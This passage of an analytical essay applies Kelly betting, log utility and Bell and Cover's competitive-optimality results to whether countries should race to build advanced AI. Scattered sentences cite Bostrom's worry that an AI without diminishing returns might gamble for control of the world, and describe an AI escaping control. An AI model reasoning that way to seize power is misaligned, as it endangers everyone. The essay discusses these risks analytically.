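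An acceleration could also be temporary. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI might improve some algorithms but not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. The total computing power needed falls by almost half, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Shortages of data, human judgment or computing power for experiments could have a similar effect. A leader that slows down after accelerating gives its rivals time to catch up, unless it uses its lead to disable them first.

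Even lasting acceleration in AI research might not bring dominance. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad ones that raise economic output. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions that automated research will soon produce nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard these technologies are to build. Claims of a decisive strategic advantage have the same weakness, since a country needs working weapons, factories or defences to turn better algorithms into lasting control over another country.

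It may be hard to tell in advance which round will be decisive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to others, and their effects compound over successive development cycles. The model implies that this compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without it. Frequent changes of leader and fast progress are therefore both weak evidence about whether the next lead will last.

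Mossin's result for people with constant relative risk aversion shows that uncertainty about how many rounds remain need not matter in itself. It matters if a decisive round changes what winners and losers end up with. Suppose a planner with log utility has a 75% chance of winning. Winning doubles the country's wealth and losing an ordinary round halves it, but losing a decisive round leaves only a thousandth of it. The planner should enter if the chance that the round is decisive is below about 22%. But if winning a decisive round multiplies the country's wealth by a thousand, the planner should enter however likely the round is to be decisive. The finality of a race is a reason for caution only if it adds more to the harm from losing than to the benefit of winning, once the planner weights each by its probability.

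## Log utility as a reason for caution in a single decision

A country facing one decisive race has no series of bets over which caution could improve its results. It may still have a reason to hold back if it values the second half of the world's future resources much less than the first. In a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, used this idea to argue for cooperation. He calls the futures he has in mind "Paretotopian", after Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off.

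### Half of a much larger total

Drexler imagines two parties that together hold everything. If the total is fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. Suppose each starts with 0.5, and the total then grows by 50%, from 1 to 1.5. With an equal split, each ends up with 0.75. If one party takes 90%, it has 1.35 and the other has 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, one party can take 900 and the other will still have 100, which is 200 times its starting amount.

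As an illustration, he measures these outcomes with log utility. Measured as a gain from the starting point, an equal split of the smaller total is worth only 41% as much to a party as taking 90% of it. For the thousandfold total, an equal split is worth 92% as much. His later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concludes that securing a substantial share then matters more than enlarging it.

Under log utility, moving from half of the total to 90% adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however large the total is, because the gain depends only on the ratio. A larger total does raise the utility of holding half, and so raises the amount a party could lose by reaching for more. But a party that could take 90% without any risk would have just as much reason to do so after a thousandfold expansion as before it. Drexler's argument therefore also depends on his premise that "greed brings risk". He argues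 that trying to take everything will provoke a conflict, which makes the expected gain from trying negative.

### When to race and when to take the share

Take a country with resources of 1 today, in a world where AI will raise the total to 1,000. It can accept a guaranteed share of 500 or race for everything. To keep the numbers simple, let the winner get the full 1,000 and the loser stay at 1. If p is the chance of winning, a country with log utility should race only if

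p ln 1,000 + (1 − p) ln 1 > ln 500.

Since ln 1 is zero, p must exceed 6.21/6.91, or about 90%. A risk-neutral country compares the averages and should race at anything above about 50%. In general, if the guaranteed share is S, the total is T and the loser ends with L, the threshold under log utility is

p = ln(S/L)/ln(T/L).

The table gives the chance of winning above which a country should race, if the guaranteed share is always half.

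| What the loser ends with | Log utility, total of 1,000 | Log utility, total of 1 million | Risk-neutral, total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 94% | 49% |
| 100 | 70% | 92% | 44% |

The case for sharing is stronger the worse it is to lose, so it is strongest in a decisive race that leaves the losers with almost nothing. This creates a tension in Drexler's argument, because he finds it reassuring that even the victim of a greedy split would be far richer than today. If the winner takes 900 and leaves the loser 100, a country with log utility should race once its chance of winning is above 73%.

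This case for caution does not depend on repetition. In a footnote, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* stresses that decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision" about a very large expansion, which differs from a series of incremental decisions. For example, suppose that two equal rivals compete only over the next doubling of the total. Each goes from 1 to 2 if they share, while the winner of a race gets 3 and the loser stays at 1. Under log utility, this race, judged on its own, is worth entering if the chance of winning is above ln 2/ln 3, or 63%. Drexler's argument is therefore weaker if the expansion arrives as many small contests, whereas Kelly's argument depends on many bets.

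The 90% threshold depends on the choice of utility function. With square-root utility it falls to 70%, and with a relative risk aversion of 2 it rises to 99.9%. Drexler suspects that log utility overstates people's greed. In a footnote, he compares a person's income doubling from $100,000 a year with the same person getting $200 million instead of $100 million. Log utility gives both doublings the same value, but most people would want the first much more. If he is right, the threshold for a thousandfold expansion should be above 90%.

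Log utility can also justify accepting a very poor deal. If the winner gets 1,000 units and the loser gets 1, a country with an even chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above the square root of 1,000, which is about 32 units, or 3% of the total. If the total were a million, it should accept anything above 0.1%. A rival that knew this could offer 5% and expect the country to take it. Drexler hopes that each side will aim for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the others, but diminishing returns alone give the stronger bargainer no reason to be fair.

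The share must also be secure, because a country that expects its partner to cheat isn't choosing between a race and a guaranteed share. If there is a 20% chance that the agreement will collapse and leave the country with 1, the threshold for racing falls from 90% to 72%. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that defences could keep everyone safe even if some parties held far more than others, but concedes that the subject needs more investigation.

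The risk of catastrophe, however, means that even a risk-neutral country should prefer a guaranteed half to racing in the earlier example. There, two evenly matched countries race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, so each has only a 42.5% chance of a safe win. If a shared project carried the same 15% risk, the risk-neutral country would be roughly indifferent between sharing and racing, while a country with log utility would still prefer to share.

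### People and machines that value resources linearly

Sam Bankman-Fried rejected log utility for people who plan to give their money away. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) quotes a Twitter thread from December 2020 in which he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly rule, someone with $100,000 should stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic.

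His reason had to do with scale. If utility is the logarithm of W plus a trillion dollars, where W is the bettor's own wealth, then utility is nearly linear for gains or losses of a few million. On this formula, a donor with $10 billion should stake all of it on a 51% chance of doubling it. But a donor with a trillion dollars of their own should refuse, because losing would halve the total. The formula favours bold bets only when the stake is small compared with the rest of the total, and in a decisive race the stake is most of the total.

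Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an interview in which the podcast host Rob Wiblin put a similar case to Bankman-Fried. Wiblin said it would be madness for an individual to gamble $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but "not so crazy" for an altruist, because the returns to doing good do not decline in the same way. He added that this holds at the scale of money any one person can make, so his claim does not cover a government, and certainly not humanity.

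Bankman-Fried's own choices were less risk-neutral than his theory. With linear utility, he would have staked the whole $100,000. His stake of half implies a relative risk aversion of about 0.76, assuming it was constant, which is closer to log utility (1) than to risk neutrality (0). *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) also argues that a truly risk-neutral donor would give everything to the charity with the highest expected value, whereas the FTX Future Fund gave to several causes. The fund might have spread its money because each cause could use only so much, but in that case its money had diminishing returns.

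Haghani and White consider indifference to risk a valid personal preference, but they have never met anyone who was close to indifferent in important financial decisions. They describe a one-time investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing, and they think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth. A 1% stake is almost exactly what the Kelly formula gives, while 0.1% corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 2. This is some evidence that people are at least as cautious as log utility implies even when they bet only once. But the evidence comes from surveys and from Haghani and White's own experience with wealthy people, and a government deciding for millions of people might have reasons to choose differently.

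In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted in the blog post *Quote of the week* (2014), Nick Bostrom observes that people will not usually bet all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. He attributes this caution to diminishing returns. He warns that an AI might not have diminishing returns, and so might be more willing to take a risky course that has some chance of giving it control of the world.

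Both of Bostrom's examples are fair bets, in which the average result equals what the gambler already has. A risk-neutral state would be indifferent to them, and a state with any risk aversion would refuse them. The examples therefore don't show that states are as cautious as log utility requires. A state could turn down both bets and still enter a race that gave it an 80% chance of winning the whole thousandfold expansion.

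States may also refuse such gambles for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns. Bostrom mentions decision rules that aim only for a good enough result, and moral rules that forbid some actions whatever the consequences. Commenters on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on his book, discussed whether the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that the United States would probably have declined an even chance of global hegemony or destruction, but that an AI with no risk aversion or moral rules might have accepted. The United States never made such an attack, possibly because its leaders thought it would be wrong.

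Some altruists hold on principle that resources have no diminishing returns. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, notes that many longtermists, who prioritize improving the far future, add up value impartially and maximize the expected total. On this view, a person who is already rich gains little from more wealth, but a thousand times the resources could support a thousand times as many people, and each of their lives counts in full. Such an altruist, it seems, should race whenever the chance of winning exceeds 50%.

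That conclusion assumes that resources are worthless in the rival's hands. If the altruist is impartial about who holds them, a safe win by the rival also produces a total of 1,000, so the altruist has little reason to race. The choice then depends on which course has the lower risk of catastrophe and how well each side would use the resources. Linear altruism supports racing only if the altruist also expects the rival to use them badly.

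The 50% threshold also depends on having an expected value to maximize. Wilkinson warns that longtermists who maximize expected value face absurd results if the value of humanity's future has no defined average. This can happen when enormous values, both good and bad, are too likely for the average to settle on any number. There would then be no threshold at 50% or any other probability.

Capping the value of any outcome would avoid this problem and make the altruist more cautious. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such approaches timid and find that they tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. Timid approaches can also make the right choice depend on events in distant regions of space and time that nobody here can affect. But the uncapped alternative, which they call reckless, faces the problems raised by the St. Petersburg game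 and Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

Log utility is unbounded, so it still faces the St. Petersburg problems, as Menger's game showed. Its advice can also depend on resources far from Earth. Suppose distant civilizations already have a million units of resources, and a planner takes the logarithm of the total everywhere. The threshold for racing on Earth then drops from 90% to about 50%, for the same reason that Bankman-Fried was willing to take large risks when he measured them against a trillion dollars. A planner who wants to use log utility as a reason for caution therefore has to decide whose resources to count.

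### A fair division among one's own hypotheses

The researcher Scott Garrabrant defends the Kelly stake without assuming repeated bets or diminishing returns. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses the term "geometric rationality" for a group of methods that tend to maximize a geometric average. This average is the product of all possible results, each raised to the power of its probability. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of the result.

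Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting treats a bettor's possible futures as people with claims on the bettor's money. A bettor who calls Alexander's coin has a 75% chance of becoming the self who was right and a 25% chance of becoming the self who was wrong. A risk-neutral bettor stakes everything, which leaves the self who was wrong with nothing. Garrabrant suggests regarding that self as the rightful owner of a quarter of the money. If the bettor has $100, the self who was right bets $75 on the call and the self who was wrong bets $25 against it. The two bets partly cancel out, leaving a net stake of $50, which is what Kelly's formula recommends. Garrabrant says this reasoning applies even to someone who bets only once.

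He also likes that log utility leads to the same net bet whether one treats people as individuals or as a group. Suppose that two people have $100 each and can bet on a coin at even odds. One thinks it has a 60% chance of landing heads and stakes $20 on heads. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of landing tails and stakes $80 on tails, so together they have a net $60 on tails. A third person, who has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, puts the chance of tails at 65% and also stakes $60 on tails. If all three had bet everything on the side they thought likelier, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third person would have had $200 on tails.

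When the selves cannot bet on either side at fair odds, he has them bargain. He uses a rule devised by the mathematician John Nash, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have if they failed to agree. Garrabrant weights the selves by their probabilities and assumes that without an agreement each would have nothing. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that failing to agree would leave each self with a fraction d of the bettor's present wealth. For Alexander's coin, the rule selects the stake fraction f that maximizes

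(1 + f − d)^0.75 × (1 − f − d)^0.25,

and the answer is f = (1 − d)/2. If d is 0, this gives the Kelly stake of half. If d is 1/2, it gives a quarter. If the selves would simply keep all their money, d is 1 and the bettor should not bet at all, which seems at least as natural a starting point as having nothing.

The same choice arises in the thousandfold race. If the selves would otherwise have nothing, a country should race if its chance of winning is above 90%, as log utility implies. If they would otherwise have the 1 that the country has today, it should race only if it is certain to win, because otherwise the losing self gains nothing and the product of the gains is zero. Garrabrant concedes that his posts skipped the question of where these zero points come from, and that he has no complete theory. Three years later, the LessWrong post *unpacking geometric rationality* was still rebuilding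 the idea from small pieces and inviting corrections.

Geometric rationality is also harder to justify for someone choosing alone, because it assumes that the unlucky self owns a quarter of the money. Only one of the two selves will ever exist, and a risk-neutral bettor already weights the unlucky one by its 25% probability. Giving that self ownership as well is a further ethical claim, which a person can reject without any error of reasoning. Someone who accepts it, and agrees that the zero point is having nothing, will bet exactly like a person with log utility.

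The idea is more convincing when a group is choosing. Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who would move to Boston rather than Atlanta because Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city. They now plan to move to Atlanta if the offer falls through, since Bob will probably do so well that it is only fair to give Alice her way if he doesn't get the job. This plan violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which Garrabrant would give up. Under that axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not reverse a preference between them.

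The example is appealing because Alice and Bob are both real people who will live with the result, as are a country's citizens. Suppose 60% of citizens expect an AI race to go well and 40% expect a disaster. If each group controlled its own share of the country's resources, the optimists could gamble only with their 60%, but a decisive race stakes everyone's future. The pessimists can then object that they did not consent, and this objection still applies if the chance of winning is above 90%.

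Garrabrant's defence of fractional Kelly is more useful to someone making a single decision. He suggests that bettors average their own estimate of the odds with the market's, to allow for their mistakes. If a bettor gives Alexander's coin a 75% chance and the market gives it 50%, the bettor should bet as if the chance were 62.5%, which reduces the Kelly stake from half of the bettor's wealth to a quarter. The same adjustment can change a decision about a race. A government that puts its chance of winning at 95%, but gives equal weight to outsiders who put it at 50%, should act on 72.5%. With log utility, it should take the guaranteed half, though it would have raced on its own estimate.

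## Betting to finish ahead of a rival

A planner with log utility cares how much a country ends up with, but many people who argue for racing care more about whether it ends up ahead. The strongest case for using the Kelly rule on a single bet assumes that the goal is to beat a rival, because that case doesn't depend on a long series of bets or on any particular utility for wealth.

The statistician Robert Bell and the information theorist Thomas Cover found this defence. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980), they considered two investors who each have one unit of capital, invest it once in the same market, and want only to finish with more money than the other. The Kelly rule at first seems a poor choice for this game, because anyone who stakes more than the Kelly bettor on one flip of Alexander's coin has a 75% chance of finishing ahead.

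A rival who can also gamble elsewhere at fair odds can do even better. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a lottery that usually pays slightly more than it costs and otherwise pays nothing, such as one that turns $1 into $1.01 with a probability of 99%. A rival who puts all their money into this lottery and then copies the Kelly bettor's stake finishes ahead 99% of the time. They win by only 1% and accept a 1% chance of ruin, but the game rewards only finishing ahead.

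In Bell and Cover's solution, the Kelly bettor buys a lottery too. Before betting, the player exchanges their unit of capital for a random amount U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The lottery is fair because U averages 1. The player then bets the Kelly fraction of U. Bell and Cover proved that this player finishes ahead with a probability of at least 1/2 against any rival in the same market, including one who buys a different lottery, as long as the two lotteries are independent. Nobody can guarantee more than 1/2, because the rival can use the same strategy.

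### Why the lottery works

The proof depends on an inequality about the ratio of the two players' wealth. Let S* be the final wealth of a Kelly bettor who has not bought a lottery, and let S be the rival's. Suppose that the Kelly bettor moved a small share ε of their money into the rival's bet. Their final wealth would be

(1 − ε)S* + εS = S* × (1 + ε(S/S* − 1)).

For small ε, this changes the expected logarithm of wealth by about ε(E[S/S*] − 1), where E stands for the average over all outcomes. The Kelly bet already maximizes the expected logarithm, so the change cannot be positive. Therefore

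E[S/S*] ≤ 1.

On Alexander's coin, the ratio averaged exactly 1 for the gambler who staked 90% on her first flip, and the same is true for any other stake fraction f:

0.75 × (1 + f)/1.5 + 0.25 × (1 − f)/0.5 = 1.

With the lottery added, the rival finishes ahead if U is less than R, where R is the ratio S/S*. Because U is uniform between 0 and 2, the probability of this is R/2 when R is at most 2, and 1 when R is larger, so it is never more than R/2. Averaged over the outcomes of the bet, the rival's chance of finishing ahead is at most E[R]/2, which is at most 1/2.

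A rival who bets everything has 2 if the bet wins, while the Kelly bettor has 1.5 times U. The rival is then ahead if U is below 4/3, which has a probability of 2/3. If the bet loses, the rival has nothing. The rival therefore finishes ahead with probability 0.75 × 2/3, or 50%, compared with 75% against a Kelly bettor without a lottery.

A rival who stakes any other fraction of their wealth on this coin, including nothing, also finishes ahead exactly half the time. The lottery therefore protects the Kelly bettor without putting rivals who bet too much or too little at a disadvantage. The protection still depends on the Kelly stake. If a player buys the same lottery and then stakes everything, a rival who stakes 99% finishes ahead 62% of the time, because the rival still has a little money when the call is wrong.

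The inequality also protects a Kelly bettor who buys no lottery, though less well. A rival's chance of finishing with at least c times as much money is at most 1/c, so it is at most 50% for twice as much and 10% for ten times as much. The all-in bettor reaches this limit, with a 75% chance of finishing with 4/3 as much as the Kelly bettor. So a Kelly bettor who makes one bet is unlikely to fall far behind but may well fall slightly behind, which could be enough to lose a winner-takes-all contest.

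### Other ways of measuring a lead

Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extended the result to any payoff that rises with the ratio of one player's wealth to the other's, such as the probability of finishing at least twice as rich as the other or the expected share of their combined wealth. The best lottery depends on the payoff, but the best bet after the lottery is always Kelly's. This holds for any number of rounds, so a player can choose the stake without knowing how long the game will last.

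The lottery is unnecessary if two players with equal capital want to maximize their expected share of the combined total, because the plain Kelly stake is already optimal. Going all in against a Kelly bettor on Alexander's coin wins 75% of the time, but gives an expected share of only 0.75 × 2/3.5, or about 43%. The case for all-in betting thus depends on caring only about who is ahead, not by how much.

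Bell and Cover also considered players who see how the bet turned out before they choose their lotteries. Taking a larger risk on the bet to enter the lottery stage with a lead does not improve a player's chance of finishing ahead. A player who bets everything on Alexander's coin has a 75% chance of leading by 4/3 to 1. If both players then choose their best lotteries, the leader stays ahead 62.5% of the time, so the total chance of finishing ahead is only 47%.

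This is also a partial reply to Samuelson, who had shown that ranking bets by which is more likely to come out ahead can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bell and Cover pointed out that comparing strategies by their expected ratios still ranks one strategy first, the one that maximizes the expected logarithm. Garivaltis (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios for Jump Diffusions*, proved similar results for continuous trading in stocks whose prices can jump. He recommends the Kelly rule to practically anybody who wants to outperform other traders over any period, but notes that Samuelson would disagree.

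### The price of the guarantee

Ramdas proved that the converse also holds. If a strategy combined with the uniform lottery wins at least half the time against every alternative, it must be the one that maximizes the expected logarithm. His subject is statistical testing, in which a researcher bets against a hypothesis and treats the winnings as evidence that it is false, but the theorem covers any bets that players can mix in any proportions.

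He also calculated that, for a person with log utility, buying the lottery is as bad as giving up 26% of their wealth, because the average of ln U is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31. One flip of Alexander's coin at the Kelly stake is worth a certain gain of 14% to the same person. The lottery and the flip together are equivalent to a certain loss of 16%, so the person would rather not play. For Harriet, whose utility is −1/W, the lottery is as bad as certain ruin, because the average of 1/U is infinite. Cautious people who cared about their own wealth would therefore refuse the strategy that guarantees an even chance of beating a rival. Ramdas says that Bell and Cover themselves declined to recommend the lottery in practice.

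The guarantee also depends on secrecy. If the rival learns U before choosing a lottery, they can aim to have slightly more than U whenever it is at most 1.5 and give up otherwise, which puts them ahead 75% of the time. In another of Ramdas's examples, the time at which the players compare their wealth depends on U, and the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead falls to 25%.

Finally, the player has to know the odds. Even with the lottery, the overconfident psychic who stakes half her money but is right only 60% of the time has a 60% chance of finishing behind a rival who does not bet.

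### Starting behind

Rivals rarely start level, so suppose that the leader has u times as much capital as the follower and that both want only to finish ahead. In Bell and Cover's solution, the leader buys the same lottery as before, which pays between 0 and 2u times the follower's capital. The follower buys a lottery that pays nothing with probability 1 − 1/u and otherwise pays a sum equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2u. Its average payment is (1/u) × u = 1, which equals the follower's capital, so this lottery is fair too. If it pays out, the two players' sums have the same distribution and each has an even chance of winning. The follower's overall chance of winning is therefore 1/(2u).

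A follower with half the leader's capital goes bust 50% of the time and wins 25%, while one with a tenth goes bust 90% of the time and wins 5%. The further behind the follower is, the higher the risk of ruin they should accept, because a narrow loss counts the same as losing everything.

A follower who cannot buy lotteries may have to take bad bets instead. Suppose that the leader has $3,000 and stakes half of it on one flip of Alexander's coin, and so finishes with either $4,500 or $1,500. A follower with $1,000 cannot catch up even by staking everything on the psychic's call. They can finish ahead only by staking more than $500 against the call, which loses 50 cents per dollar on average but gives them a 25% chance of success. The leader can prevent this by staking less than $1,000, which leaves them with more than $2,000 whatever happens. In this contest, the follower should therefore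 make a bet that is never optimal under the Kelly rule, and the leader should stake less than the Kelly amount.

Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, found the same difficulty in a model of biological lineages that compete to be the largest after a limited number of generations. If starting sizes do not vary randomly, the strategy most likely to beat a given rival depends on the rival's strategy and the number of generations, and it is not necessarily Kelly's. A population could therefore keep changing as each successful strategy is replaced by one that beats it. When Tal and Tran randomized the starting sizes, the strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm became a stable solution. It remained one when they added a small risk of extinction along the way, but they do not claim that this holds for a large risk, which is the case that worries people about AI.

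### Caring about the size of the lead

A follower who wants as large a share as possible, rather than first place, has much less reason to gamble. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, modeled an investor who maximizes her expected share of the wealth she and one other investor hold together. If the other investor follows the Kelly rule, so should she, whether she is richer or poorer. If the other investor departs slightly from the Kelly stake, she should depart from it in the same direction if she is richer and in the opposite direction if she is poorer. She should never go further than the other investor in the same direction.

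The table applies their criterion to one flip of Alexander's coin. It gives the stake that maximizes an investor's expected share when she starts with two thirds, half or one third of the combined wealth.

| Rival's stake | Best stake with two thirds | Best stake with half | Best stake with one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| 50% (Kelly) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 62% | 55% | 43% |

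If a rival stakes 80% and the flip goes wrong, the rival loses most of their money. Each dollar a poorer investor has kept then adds a lot to her share of the remaining total, so she should stake less than the Kelly fraction. A richer investor would own most of the total after a bad flip anyway, so she gains more by keeping up with the rival after a good one.

The advice to a follower who cares only about winning is nearly the reverse of Kelly's. A country with a third of the resources would keep that share by copying a leader who bets as Kelly advises. If only first place mattered, it would have to take large risks, including the risk of losing everything. Describing the AI race as winner-takes-all therefore gives the country that is behind a reason to be reckless.

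### When only a target counts

The total needed to beat a rival changes as the rival bets. In a classic book on gambling, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage treated the older, simpler problem of reaching a fixed sum. A gambler bets at even odds until they either reach the target or go broke. Schweinsberg summarizes the main results in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. If the gambler wins less than half the time, the best strategy is bold play, staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. If the gambler wins more than half the time and must bet in whole units, Sheldon Ross proved that the best strategy is timid play, staking one unit each time.

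Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains why the size of the bets matters. Let p be the chance of winning a flip and r = (1 − p)/p. A gambler who has x units, bets one unit at a time and wants to reach a units succeeds with probability

(1 − r^x)/(1 − r^a).

If the goal is to double one's money, a = 2x and this becomes 1/(1 + r^x). Smaller bets increase x, so the chance of success rises toward certainty if the game is favourable (r below 1) and falls toward zero if it is unfavourable (r above 1). The table compares Alexander's coin with one that wins 40% of the time. Each stake is a fixed sum, given as a share of the gambler's starting money.

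| Stake each time | Chance of doubling, 75% coin | Average number of flips, 75% coin | Chance of doubling, 40% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 1 | 40% |
| Half | 90% | 3.2 | 31% |
| A quarter | 99% | 7.8 | 16% |
| A tenth | 99.998% | 20 | 1.7% |

Small bets take longer to reach a target. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) describes a gambler who wins 60% of flips and wants to turn $100 into $200. Betting everything at once succeeds 60% of the time and takes one flip. Betting a dollar at a time is almost certain to succeed but takes 500 flips on average. Betting a tenth of current wealth each time, which is half the Kelly stake, succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 flips.

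They then imagine that the gambler owes the money to a loan shark who will kill them if they miss a deadline. Breiman solved this kind of problem for coins, and working backwards from the last flip gives the best stake. On Alexander's coin, a second flip does not improve the 75% chance of doubling one's money. With three flips left, the gambler can stake half their money first. If they win, they have two chances to win the half they still need, and if they lose, they can still reach the target by doubling what is left twice. This raises the chance of success to 84%.

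A target therefore justifies staking everything only when it is far away and time is short. A gambler with $1,000, one coin flip left and a target of $1,300 should stake $300. This gives the same 75% chance of success as staking everything, and leaves $700 after a loss. The same reasoning applies to a government that sees AI dominance as a target. If it has several favourable opportunities left, small bets are safer and more likely to succeed, and if it has only one, it should stake no more than it needs to reach the target. A government that wrongly thought it was on its last bet could lower its chance of success by staking too much at once instead of making several small bets.

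### Applying this to an AI race

The investors in Bell and Cover's game cannot affect each other's returns. One investor's purchases do not change the market, and one investor's bankruptcy does not hurt the other. But competitors in an AI race directly change each other's chances, for example by hiring each other's researchers or pushing each other to skip safety tests.

Pontiggia (2005), in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, studied two players who compete in rounds until one holds all the money. In one version, a handicapped player who stakes a against a rival's b wins the round with probability w × a/(a + b), where the handicap w is below 1. In equilibrium, the handicapped player stakes everything in every round and the other stakes one unit. If each starts with five units and w is 0.8, the handicapped player wins the game about 16% of the time. Without the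 handicap, each would win half the time whatever they staked. If the chance of winning a round were instead fixed, the handicapped player would also do best to stake one unit.

*A new class of probabilities in the n-person red-and-black game* (2021) constructs a favourable game in which players should bet boldly and an unfavourable one in which they should bet timidly, the opposite of what Dubins, Savage and Ross found for fixed odds. Knowing that a race offers good odds is therefore not enough to choose a stake if the stakes help to determine the odds. A growth rule is compatible with some competition for returns. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (Drokin and Zhitlukhin, 2019) proves that a unique relative growth optimal strategy exists in a market where investors compete for the same asset payoffs. But a catastrophe that destroys every competitor is a different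 kind of interaction.

A government would also struggle to find a fair lottery, because it cannot exchange its laboratories and chips for a random quantity with the same average. The gambles open to a country that is behind, such as deploying a system before testing it properly, may well make its position worse on average, and other countries bear part of the risk. Without a fair lottery, Bell and Cover's theorem no longer guarantees the Kelly bettor an even chance of winning, and a more reckless rival could win most of the time.

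The more serious problem is that rank is a bad way to judge a race that might kill everyone. If an AI escapes control and destroys both sides, neither finishes ahead. Ramdas counts a tie as half a win, which is harmless between investors. Suppose a country has a 25% chance of winning safely if it is careful. If it is reckless, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both sides, and its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is still 25%. Recklessness lowers its overall chance of a safe win to 15%, but the ties add 20 points, so its score rises from 25% to 35%. It would therefore prefer to be reckless even though that makes victory less likely. Counting a tie as a loss for both sides hardly helps. The country would then treat catastrophe and a safe loss as equally bad, and it would accept a 74% risk of catastrophe to raise its chance of winning from 25% to 26%.

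Hardly anyone holds such preferences consistently. Even people who consider a rival's victory a disaster usually think extinction would be worse, and once they admit this, they have to say how much worse. That requires weighing outcomes by their value, which they cannot do with the theorem about finishing ahead.

Bell and Cover's proof also requires that players can mix bets. It derives the expected-ratio inequality by moving a small share of the Kelly bettor's money into the rival's bet, which is impossible if players can only stake everything or nothing. With only those two choices on Alexander's coin, staking everything makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity, so the Kelly bettor stakes nothing and buys the uniform lottery for protection. A rival who stakes everything has 2 units after a correct call, more than the lottery can pay, and finishes ahead 75% of the time. If a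 country can only enter an AI race completely or stay out, the best one-shot argument for Kelly betting does not show that the strategy would protect it from a rival that enters.

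## Partial investment in racing as a fractional stake

A country can enter an AI race partially. Its government can put 1% of its budget into AI or 10%, and it can let its laboratories train new models while delaying their release. A stake fraction below 1 limits how much a bettor can lose. A gambler who stakes half of $1,000 on Alexander's coin and loses still has $500. Most half-measures in an AI race would leave a losing country with nothing comparable, so racing at moderate intensity is not generally equivalent to betting a fraction of one's wealth as Kelly advises.

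### What would count as the stake

The obvious candidate for a fractional stake is the share of a country's money or computing power that goes into the race. Investing only part of these resources limits financial losses, since a country that spends 5% of its income on AI keeps the other 95% if the technology disappoints. But a victorious rival or an uncontrolled AI could take that 95% as well.

A country could also race more slowly. In Tan's model of the race, the probability that an AI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which research makes the AI safer. If λ is 0.5 a year, the risk of catastrophe is 37% after two years of research, 14% after four and 5% after six. A smaller stake in a casino reduces how much the gambler can lose, whereas slowing down reduces only the chance that the country loses everything. The Kelly rule therefore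 still prohibits racing as long as any risk of catastrophe remains.

One of Alexander's readers suggested cars as a technology for which a fractional stake makes sense. The reader thought an America with half its people in car-dependent suburbs would probably be pleasant, since anyone who disliked them could live elsewhere, and that the trouble came from planning almost everything around the car. In this example, the other half of the country is a true reserve. A government could similarly keep AI out of its courts, but this would only protect the courts from AI that gives bad legal advice, not from AI that takes over the country.

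Kelly also assumes that a winning bet pays in proportion to the stake and that the stake does not affect the chance of winning. Neither assumption holds in a decisive race, where the winner gets the same prize whatever it spent and a country that spends more improves its chance of winning. If the prize and the chance were both fixed, a country should spend the smallest sum that allowed it to enter. Its only reason to spend more is to improve its chance.

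### Refusal as a full stake

A reader told Alexander that refusing a technology is the real 100% bet. The reader argued that refusal, unlike pursuit, can't be partial, so it makes sense only for someone who is certain that the critics are right. The reader added that nobody has the authority to enforce a ban on AI anyway.

Under the Kelly rule, a gambler should stake nothing on a bet he believes is unfavourable, such as an even-odds bet he expects to win 45% of the time. He doesn't need to be certain of losing, so the reply is wrong on that point. It works better as an objection to the idea that staking nothing is safe. If a rival will build advanced AI regardless, and the abstaining country would lose everything if the rival won, then the country cannot stake less than everything.

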